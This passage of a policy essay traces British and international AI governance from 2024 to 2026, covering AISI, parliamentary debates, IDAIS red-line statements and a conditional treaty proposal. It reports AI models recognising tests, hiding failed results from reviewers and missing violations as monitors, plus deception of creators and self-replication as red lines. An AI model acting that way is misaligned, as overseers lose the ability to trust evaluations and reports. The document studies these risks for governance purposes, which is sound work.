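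Three days after the summit ended, Kyle's department renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, or AISI. Sunak had wanted the institute to examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, but the government now said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. AI Now considered that use itself dangerous because the models have cyber vulnerabilities.

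The narrower remit suited a conditional scheme in one way, because weapons, hacking and loss of control are the dangers for which people have proposed tripwires. But security agencies publish less, so outsiders may find it harder to tell whether a warning has been given. Kyle used Sunak's reasoning in a letter to Parliament about the institute, writing that "we do not yet know the full extent" of the risks from the models themselves and that the country must not ignore them. He was still justifying testing by how little was known about the risks, and the bill that was supposed to follow had no date.

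### The Lords debate on a moratorium

On 29 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked in the House of Lords what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (House of Lords, 2026). ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, had supported him. Lord Hunt accepted that it was a bad time for international agreements, but recalled that states had agreed on nuclear arms reductions in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s.

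Hunt also used a British precedent that Baroness Harding had raised three days earlier. Baroness Warnock's committee on in vitro fertilisation proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos. It set this limit well before anyone could reach it, since scientists could then keep an embryo alive for only two days. The rule later became part of a framework that Harding thought had helped British embryology. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said a Lords committee had recommended the same method for AI eight years before, but governments had not followed it.

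Some peers who shared Hunt's fears did not call for a moratorium. The Conservative Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump's administration would neither regulate AI nor help others do so. She wanted to require companies and researchers to tell the government what they were doing. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, said after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He asked for a consultation on giving AISI a legal basis and compelling companies to open their models to it. For the Conservatives, Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme, and that a one-sided halt would leave its development to North Korea or al-Qaeda. He preferred that Britain spend heavily on testing and on kill switches it could offer to everyone.

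Baroness Foster accused the government of a "wait and see" approach. Clement-Jones pointed out that AISI had only advisory powers, and that ministers had produced neither a consultation nor a draft 18 months after the promise of binding regulation. He also objected that ministers regulated the use of AI and not its development, which would not help once a system was cleverer than its regulators.

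Baroness Lloyd, the minister, confirmed that most AI systems would be regulated at the point of use by each sector's existing regulators. Since nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, the government would proceed by "evidence-based foresight". AISI had tested more than 30 models, and companies had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. The government thought this "the best way to proceed". AISI was also tracking abilities that might help AI evade human control, and a funding consortium was distributing £15 million for research on alignment, or getting AI to act as people intend. AISI had recently begun to coordinate a network whose ten members, including the United States and the EU, compare evaluation methods.

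Lloyd said that the government was prepared to take further action, but declined to speculate about legislation. She did not say what AISI would have to find before ministers sought a moratorium, or even published a bill. The number of models tested shows that the institute was busy and that companies were cooperating, but not what a test result could lead to, which is what Tarassenko and Clement-Jones had asked. In an answer to Hunt on 26 January, the government had told the House of Lords that AISI's findings would inform the existing regulators. But those regulators oversee health, finance or broadcasting, and none of them is responsible for overseeing a company that is training a more capable model.

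### The voluntary system under strain

The evidence became more worrying over the year, and for several months ministers responded with advice. In April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were learning to find software weaknesses, work that once required rare expertise. In the summer, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, including one run by AISI.

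Access to the models then became uncertain. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined AISI testing. Neither company broke the law, because testing in Britain was voluntary. One of the conditions for legislation in the 2024 white paper response was a lack of confidence that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises, and these reports were fairly good grounds for such doubts. But an earlier government had issued that response, and Labour did not have to apply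 its test.

Parliament pressed for more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) said the government had focused on growth while taking important steps on some risks, especially in national security. It found the law "patchy and confused" and called for immediate action. The same month, more than 70 lawmakers sought a ban on superintelligence, which No 10 rejected. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That statement does not commit the government to any action and could not be shown to be false.

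Narayan gave a fuller account on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), comparing the moment to the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which began with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws. The government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. AISI, with more than a hundred technical experts, would help shape international standards.

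The comparison doesn't quite support the policy. In Narayan's history, the laws were passed before there were inspectors to enforce them, whereas Britain in 2026 had inspectors but no law for them to enforce. They could test AI developers' models only with the developers' consent.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry the next day. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of four large developers, then questioned AISI and senior officials.

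The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), came out on 18 November. Its members praised AISI but found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Voluntary cooperation, they wrote, did not guarantee that AISI would see a model before release, that a company would disclose an incident, or that anyone would act when the public assessment of a model differed from the company's. They listed ten gaps:

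- no definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds of risk
- no statutory powers to get access to models
- no independent verification of what companies claim about safety
- too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
- no required evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
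- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- inadequate rules on liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

A conditional scheme would require filling several of these gaps. Without thresholds, no finding can count as a trigger. Without access and verification, the state depends on the companies to learn whether a trigger has occurred, and if it has no power to halt deployment, it can do little in response. The fifth gap concerns the burden of proof.

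The committee conceded that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. It wanted five kinds of measure to work together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation with a convention on AI safety. Alongside the report, it asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure such a convention in 2027.

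### The letter of 29 November

Eleven days later AISI's directors sent the prime minister a four-page warning about the use of AI to develop AI, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute had been testing simple forms of this ability for some time, as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, gives many of the figures, and Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) quotes several passages.

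The first findings are about how much of the work AI already does. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI reported that for each day a researcher worked, they directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents completed almost half of these several-hour research tasks without human help. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

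Faisal notes that nobody had independently audited these company figures. They are also hard to compare, since OpenAI measured hours and costs and Anthropic measured who led the work. METR, which had seen internal data, provided something closer to an outside check. It estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had meanwhile become the first that the company rated "High" for self-improvement.

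The second set of findings concerns oversight. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people had read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The unread records did not necessarily contain anything serious, but the company depended on one AI system to determine what its staff should know about the agents.

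AISI had examined GPT-6.2 Astra and found that the model suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of the runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. The model also hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI had it check another model's behaviour, it missed 19 per cent of the known violations, and 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. Faisal gives these percentages as shares of the transcripts reviewed, which is equivalent if every transcript contained one violation. These results are unwelcome for anyone who hopes that AI can oversee AI or who relies on written reasoning to see what a model is doing. Newer models also solve more complex problems without writing out their intermediate steps.

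These results weaken the testing method that the British approach relies on, and they support the warning in the 2026 International AI Safety Report about models that can recognise a test. The institute could still tell that the model had recognised the test, which was useful evidence.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that no known method could ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety and security techniques would work on more capable systems. AI systems might take over more of the development work, and development might speed up while people became less able to monitor it. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them.

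The AI Security Institute published an explanation of the mechanism, *Technical primer*, on the day the letter became public. It describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and the research produces more capable AI. *Technical primer* defines recursive self-improvement as the complete automation of this loop, with no need for people. It stresses that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. A speed-up would leave less time to prepare for other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as Karnofsky had also feared. Each generation of AI would also have a larger part in shaping the next.

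The institute also found that companies now use their most capable models internally for months before any public body sees them, and may never release some of them. A rule that applies when a product goes on sale, or when a hospital or bank begins to use it, comes too late for a danger that arises while a company is building the next model. Lloyd had defended the government's policy of regulation at the point of use in January, ten months before the institute she had praised described this risk.

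### Burnham's four guardrails

Prime Minister Andy Burnham read from the letter on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the Commons committee chairs who question the prime minister. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that AI improving itself without people appeared to have come a lot closer in recent months. Some people in the AI companies had also told him that intervention was needed. He was concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks too, because the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham did not want to create a sense of doom, and said that AI would bring great gains in health and productivity.

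The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the international agreement his government proposed. People must be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks, and Burnham suggested to the committee that these experts might be embedded in the laboratories. Finally, AI should serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

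Burnham wanted governments to agree on these points as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and other countries could draw on its expertise. At home, Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A cybersecurity bill already before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not regulate the development of frontier AI.

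The government decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In 2023 ministers had given a different reason for delay, that they did not understand the technology well enough to legislate. By the end of 2026 they had an official warning about it and were waiting for other states before passing a domestic law. There is a respectable argument for this order, because a British rule cannot stop a race between American and Chinese companies. But Britain could have started on its own, since an agreement on independent checks would still need national laws to carry it out.

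The guardrail on independent checks soon met an obstacle when Anthropic refused to give Byrne the full version of METR's assessment. The company had removed a good deal of evidence from it. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but said the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers to accelerate. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The concern about acceleration has some merit, since publishing methods for faster AI research would make the danger worse. A legal right for AISI to read such material in confidence would meet the objection, but the committee had found that AISI had no such right.

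### Whether any British text named a trigger

No official text from these three years names a measurable finding about AI that would oblige the British government to legislate or to seek a halt. The 2024 white paper response listed conditions for legislating, but ministers would judge whether they were met, and a law was the only consequence mentioned. Labour's manifesto set no condition. Lloyd's "evidence-based foresight" and Narayan's "wherever necessary" leave what counts as evidence or necessity to be decided later.

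Britain and its partners named two dangerous capabilities in their joint statement at Seoul in May 2024. This went further than any purely British document, but they left the thresholds and the response undecided. Two and a half years later, the Commons committee still put missing thresholds first among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

Burnham's position is closer to a red line than to a trigger, though he used the language of a trigger when he spoke of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. His line in the sand is the principle that people must always keep control, which forbids an outcome but does not identify the evidence that would start a response. Neither he nor AISI has said what share of research led by AI, or what test result, would mark the tipping point, so Anthropic's 26 per cent could be far short of it or close to it.

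A draft bill from outside the government, ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, draws a more definite line. It classes automated AI research as something that accelerates the path to superintelligence. The definition covers work meant to enable AI systems, acting with material autonomy, to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent", and the bill lists such work, from choosing hypotheses to managing whole research projects. Lawyers would argue about "material" and "substantial", but a regulator could begin to apply the definition. Going by the figures in AISI's letter, some companies might already fall within it, which is perhaps one reason a government hoping for their cooperation would hesitate to adopt it.

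The Warnock committee's 14-day rule shows that a numerical limit can be set without complete understanding. The committee made a judgement about where to stop while the science was still far from that point. Researchers could count the days, but there is no equally simple measure of how far AI has taken over its own development. AISI's standards for the Miami meeting are the next place one might appear.

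### Two readings of 2026

Supporters of the British approach can point to how quickly the final steps happened. AISI sent its letter on a Sunday, and by Monday afternoon the prime minister had quoted it to Parliament, published it and asked other governments to act. He could do so because an earlier government had hired experts and started testing when many people still considered the danger speculative. Burnham gave Sunak credit for this. The institute could combine its own experiments with information from several companies, whereas each company mainly knows its own models.

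On this view, the delay also avoided a bad law. A statute drafted in 2023 would probably have covered chatbots and model releases. It might have missed the use of unreleased models to build new ones, in which case Parliament would now have to amend it. The government can use what AISI has learned to write a better law and to propose standards that other countries may take seriously because Britain has done the work to support them.

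The opposing reading begins with the bill promised in July 2024. The Transformer commentary on the Californian bill estimates that a law takes about 24 months to make. At that pace, work begun in July 2024 would have produced a law by July 2026, and ministers would have had powers of access before Anthropic bypassed AISI in September. A bill begun in December 2026 would become law at the end of 2028, and METR's estimate suggests that models are now improving about twice as fast as before.

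Delay may also have deprived Britain of evidence. Many of the powers that the committee found missing are ways to gather information, by examining models, receiving reports of incidents and protecting employees who speak up. Parliament could have granted these powers without first knowing how dangerous AI was. Without them, AISI's letter drew heavily on what companies had chosen to disclose, and the public cannot tell what the companies left out. This weakens Sunak's argument that understanding should come before law, because some of that understanding required a law.

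The letter's uncertainty is a further difficulty. The directors reported that capabilities might outrun understanding of the risk, not that this understanding had matured. Burnham treated this as a reason to act at once, abandoning the premise of 2023 but keeping the institute that came out of it. A government that had held to the 2024 conditions could have cited the letter's phrase "highly uncertain" as a reason for more research.

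The favourable reading is right about the institute, which did the preparatory half of a conditional policy better than a company could have alone. On legislation, the record fits the charge of delay more closely. Ministers did not turn any finding into a binding duty on developers, and when a strong warning came, they chose to wait for another event. Britain does not control that event. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Burnham needs the support of the United States and China. The American administration had refused to sign even the Paris declaration.

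It is harder to say how much Britain has lost by delaying. A British law could have required OpenAI and Anthropic to submit the models they sell in Britain, but it could hardly have governed what they do with unreleased models in California. A company that disliked the terms could also have kept its product out of the country. Google DeepMind, however, has its headquarters in London, so a British inspector with legal powers could have started there.

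## The Venice statement by Chinese and Western scientists

Britain could not on its own govern American and Chinese developers, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed on very little. Scientists from China and the West nevertheless signed joint proposals in Beijing and then in Venice in 2024. The Venice statement covers most of what a conditional scheme between states would need, including national authorities, warning thresholds and ways to check a rival's claims, but it leaves many details open.

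### Talks outside government

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings at which AI scientists and governance specialists discuss extreme risks and write a joint statement. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the first took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, hosts the dialogues. FAR.AI, a research organisation, explains in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* that the forum's founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, helped develop the first dialogue and ran the forum as a FAR.AI project until late 2024.

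Later meetings included Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, as well as people from AI companies. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement. A researcher at Anthropic signed the Venice statement, as did Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, which published Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments the same month.

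The scientists spoke for themselves, so neither Washington nor Beijing formally had to approve the text or concede anything. Officials at a summit speak for their states, and other governments may hold them to what they sign. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, so its praise of the statement's "historic significance" needs some discounting.

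Because the dialogues are informal, their statements bind no government. Most participants also took catastrophic risk seriously before they came, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other scientists think. However, on the second day in Beijing they presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who by IDAIS's own account "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice they met policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed the statement.

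### The Beijing red lines

The Beijing meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024, and 24 experts signed its statement, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they agreed that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
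- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities as well as acts, so a model could cross them in a laboratory before it had hurt anyone. Someone would have to discover the ability by testing. The line on deception protects those tests, because the other lines are hard to enforce if a model can hide its abilities. A regulator could not apply words such as "unduly" and "substantially" without numbers or worked examples. The scientists recognised this and asked for methods of measuring the lines to be developed before there was a meaningful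 risk of anyone crossing them.

They also wrote a "roadmap" to enforcement. Governments would immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. National regulators would adopt aligned rules, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. But the roadmap did not say who would conduct the audit, who would decide that a system had crossed a line, or what would happen in the days after that decision. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, describes the next dialogue as an attempt to find concrete ways to prevent breaches.

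### Preparing for an emergency

About 30 people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) at the meeting in Venice from 5 to 8 September. A public good benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it, so too few people usually pay. The signatories wanted states to treat AI safety as an area of scientific cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

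Under the proposed emergency preparedness agreements, each state would first create an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its own territory. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on tripwires, incident reporting and contingency plans. It would also ensure that every member adopted a minimum set of measures, including tripwires and requirements that developers register their models and disclose information about them. The scientists wanted this work to begin regardless of how soon people expected advanced AI to arrive.

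They did not describe step by step how an alarm would be handled, but their measures suggest a rough sequence. Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model has crossed a tripwire for copying itself. The laboratory would report this to its national authority, where the model would already be registered. The authority would notify its counterparts abroad through the incident-reporting system and carry out its part of the contingency plan. The other authorities could then check their own registers for similar models. After the emergency, experts and officials would update the list of approved safety practices.

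Notification is probably the weakest step in this sequence. A government that learns of a dangerous ability may also consider it valuable, and the statement sets no deadline for telling others. It also does not specify who declares an emergency or whether the contingency plan could halt development. The technology site Futurism found the statement vague about the risks and about where the new body would sit.

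For enforcement, the scientists again suggested making market access depend on compliance. This could work on a company that wants to export, but it would have much less effect on a military laboratory or a company that uses its best model only for its own research.

### The safety assurance framework

The safety assurance framework applies the Beijing red lines to individual models. The scientists proposed an early-warning threshold for each danger, a level of ability at which a model might cross or approach a red line. Anthropic's first policy had a similar margin, though Anthropic set it and ran the tests itself. The Venice signatories said they were building on such company policies and wanted to harmonise them.

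A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories defined more strictly than Bengio and his colleagues had in their Science paper a few months before. The safety case had to be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. Good test results would not be enough, because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. When the evidence is thin, a model below the threshold can therefore go ahead unless someone finds a problem, while a model above it has to wait until its developer can show that it is safe.

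The signatories wanted states to require regular tests for dangerous abilities and pre-release audits by outsiders with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. For models above the threshold, states "could" also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment, but the statement's opening summary mentions a safety case only before deployment. This ambiguity is serious because a rule that covers only deployment would not apply to the unreleased models that AISI warned about in 2026.

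In 2024 nobody could have written a safety case of this quality for a very advanced system, and the signatories acknowledged that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. If regulators applied the framework strictly, it would stop every model above the threshold until someone had developed that science. It would work as a moratorium that begins with a test result and ends with a convincing proof of safety. A regulator under commercial pressure might accept a weaker case, and the statement gives no figure for how much risk could remain.

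Developers would still have obligations after a model was approved, since it may behave differently once many users and other AI systems interact with it. The signatories suggested continuous automated checks of its behaviour, central databases of incidents and reports on where critical systems depend on AI. Software could also shut a model down safely if someone ran it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. Countries could have different frameworks, provided each recognised the others' as equivalent.

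### Checking what a rival claims

A safety case approved by the Chinese government might not reassure the US government, or vice versa. Thierer's objection that rivals will not keep the rules applies strongly here. The signatories responded by proposing a research programme. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. Earlier, in Beijing, the scientists had asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

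The research would start with methods that let a state check a developer's test results, and whether promised safeguards were in place, without exposing the developer's secrets. Such methods might settle disputes like the one over Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to give a British committee chair the full METR assessment. States might later use the same techniques to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. IDAIS lists independent audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

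The Venice signatories took the problem of cheating more seriously than METR or Karnofsky had, but they had no solution yet and proposed research to find one. If capabilities advance faster than this research, a warning may come before any state can tell whether another is complying. In an interview published by Zhao (2026) at Fudan University, Venice signatory Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum discussed how verification had become a key issue in AI governance over the past year. Over the same period, binding regulation of companies had slowed and enthusiasm for the AI safety summits had faded.

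### How far Venice waits for evidence

The statement belongs to the conditional position only in part, because its measures would start at different times.

| Measure | When it would start |
|---|---|
| National authorities, registration, incident reporting, contingency plans | At once |
| Regular testing, and outside audits before release | At once |
| Research on verification | At once |
| Safety case from the developer | When a model passes an early-warning threshold |
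| Expert approval before further training or deployment | When a model passes the threshold, if the state requires it |
| International regime to prevent models that could pose catastrophic risks | "In the longer term" |

Only the measures that restrict a particular model depend on evidence about that model. The scientists thought the general evidence of danger was already strong enough to justify institutions and legal duties. Under the Venice proposals, a developer would have to accept testing and audits before anyone had found anything alarming, whereas the British ministers left testing voluntary.

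"Prepare now, restrict on warning" is a fair description of the statement's first two proposals, but it fits the last measure in the table less well. A regime to "prevent the development" of potentially catastrophic models sounds like a prohibition, and the signatories named no evidence that would trigger it. A supporter of an immediate ban could read the measure as a promise of one, while a more cautious reader could see it as a distant aim. That ambiguity may have made the statement easier to sign. People who simply want to wait for evidence can't claim the statement as support.

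The thresholds have no numbers. The signatories said scientists first had to reach wider agreement on the risks and the red lines, which postponed the most contentious part of the scheme. Karnofsky's sketch of tripwires, published three months later, was far more specific about AI abilities but covered relations between states in much less detail.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth dialogue, on deception by AI systems, took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners. According to IDAIS, the participants concluded that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. The scientists had treated deception as something for governments to prevent when they met in Beijing 16 months earlier, but in Shanghai they cited examples and case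 studies of it.

The examples did not necessarily mean that a system had crossed the Beijing line, which concerns a model that can consistently mislead its overseers. But they came close enough to raise the question of what an early warning would have led to, and no international body existed to receive one. The scientists again called for safety assurance from developers and for verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate them. They also asked for systems that are safe by design, rather than systems that developers try to make safe afterwards. They then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that China's official World AI Conference opened in the same city the next day with a speech by Premier Li Qiang.

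The organisers planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026, but the Shanghai statement is the latest they are known to have published.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, two months after Shanghai, a much larger group of more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as the UN General Assembly met in New York. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. The signatories wanted governments to have an international agreement on red lines in operation by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Bengio told the UN Security Council about the call the same week, according to Segerie, who directs the French centre.

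Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state among the first signatories. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but the companies' chief executives did not. By mid-2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations supported the campaign. The supporting organisations include PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu.

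Such different organisations could sign partly because the call named no red lines. The organisers left the definitions to scientists and diplomats, and offered only examples. Some examples concern what people do with AI, such as giving it authority over a nuclear launch. A state can ban that without measuring any model's abilities, and the United States and China had agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI systems can do, such as replicate themselves without permission. Banning these requires the tests and thresholds that the Venice signatories had asked for.

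Unlike the conditional position, the call set a date by which governments were to agree, whatever the evidence showed in the meantime. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Segerie's explanation that "the goal is not to react after a major incident occurs". A date has the advantage that nobody can dispute whether it has arrived, but a government that misses it loses little because the call attached no consequence to failure.

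The campaign held six workshops in five countries in six months, and says the same six dangers came up at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The agreement may have been a little looser than this suggests, because *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), The Future Society's report on one of the workshops, also has chapters on AI control of critical infrastructure and on human rights. Setting a threshold for each danger is also much harder than agreeing on the list.

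### The deadline in December 2026

The organisers' plan for 2026 was more modest than the text people had signed. The plan was for states to endorse some first red lines at the February summit in India, and for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to produce a clear list in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Even if every step had succeeded, enforcement would still have been some way off.

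The campaign's own account of its progress mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but no endorsement of red lines by the governments there. The consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Transformer had predicted at the launch that American opposition would keep the call from achieving much in practice.

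Others made similar calls in September. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for red lines and independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. President Xi Jinping had already spoken in July of "early warning and emergency response systems", which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes as a sign of willingness to coordinate.

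One of the campaign's example red lines was a ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. In November, states discussing autonomous weapons at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). This is a discouraging precedent, because a ban on a type of weapon is easier to define than a ban on self-replication or deception.

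By early December, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, states had not reached the agreement the call demanded. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would be almost a year after that deadline. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted countries to have independent ways of evaluating powerful systems and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The Venice signatories had asked for much the same in September 2024, to prepare for an emergency they thought could come at any time.

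## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Venice signatories described institutions that states should build but did not draft a treaty that would oblige a government to stop a training run. Otto Barten proposed one two months later. He directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a foundation that began work in Amsterdam in May 2021 and tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. He and two co-authors turned the proposal into a paper, published in March 2025.

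### From a pause to a promise to pause

Barten was at first closer to the campaigners for an immediate halt. His TIME author page, *Otto Barten*, lists a July 2023 article calling a pause humanity's best bet for preventing extinction and a May 2024 article on how to achieve one. On 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump's election, he proposed a milder policy in TIME. States would sign a treaty now but halt development only if AI came too close to loss of control, the point at which people can no longer stop an AI system from pursuing harmful goals.

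The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would then halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. Barten took the if-then idea from the Science paper by Bengio, Hinton and others, but had states make the commitment instead of companies. A company's commitment covers only its own models, whereas a signatory state would have to stop every developer on its territory, including those that had made no commitment themselves.

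Barten wanted the treaty in place early because AI can advance suddenly. The transformer, introduced in 2017, made modern language models possible, and he thought another such breakthrough might lead to human-level AI within a few months of training. Diplomats could not negotiate a treaty in that time. He also doubted that alignment research would make a treaty unnecessary. The research had progressed more slowly than AI, people disagree about which values an AI should have, and an aligned system would not necessarily stop a dangerous one that someone else had built.

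Barten left it to the AI safety institutes to decide how close is too close. They know how to test models, and as public bodies they are independent of the companies. In the article's only numerical example, a laboratory could keep developing a general-purpose AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below 0.002 per cent a year, or one in 50,000. He described this as the risk that society accepts for nuclear reactors. The later paper cites an American goal of keeping a reactor's risk of core damage below one in 10,000 a year, a limit five times as high.

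Both figures are only illustrations. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts and from decades of operation, but nobody has a comparable record for loss of control, so a better figure would not fix the comparison. In practice, the institutes would have to judge whether a model was too close to loss of control.

### What earlier proposals have in common

For the paper, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals made since 2023 for international agreements on AI safety. They compared the proposed thresholds, the rules that would apply above those thresholds, and the legal forms, and used related research to judge what was feasible. They left out unemployment, inequality and environmental damage because the proposals offered little to address them.

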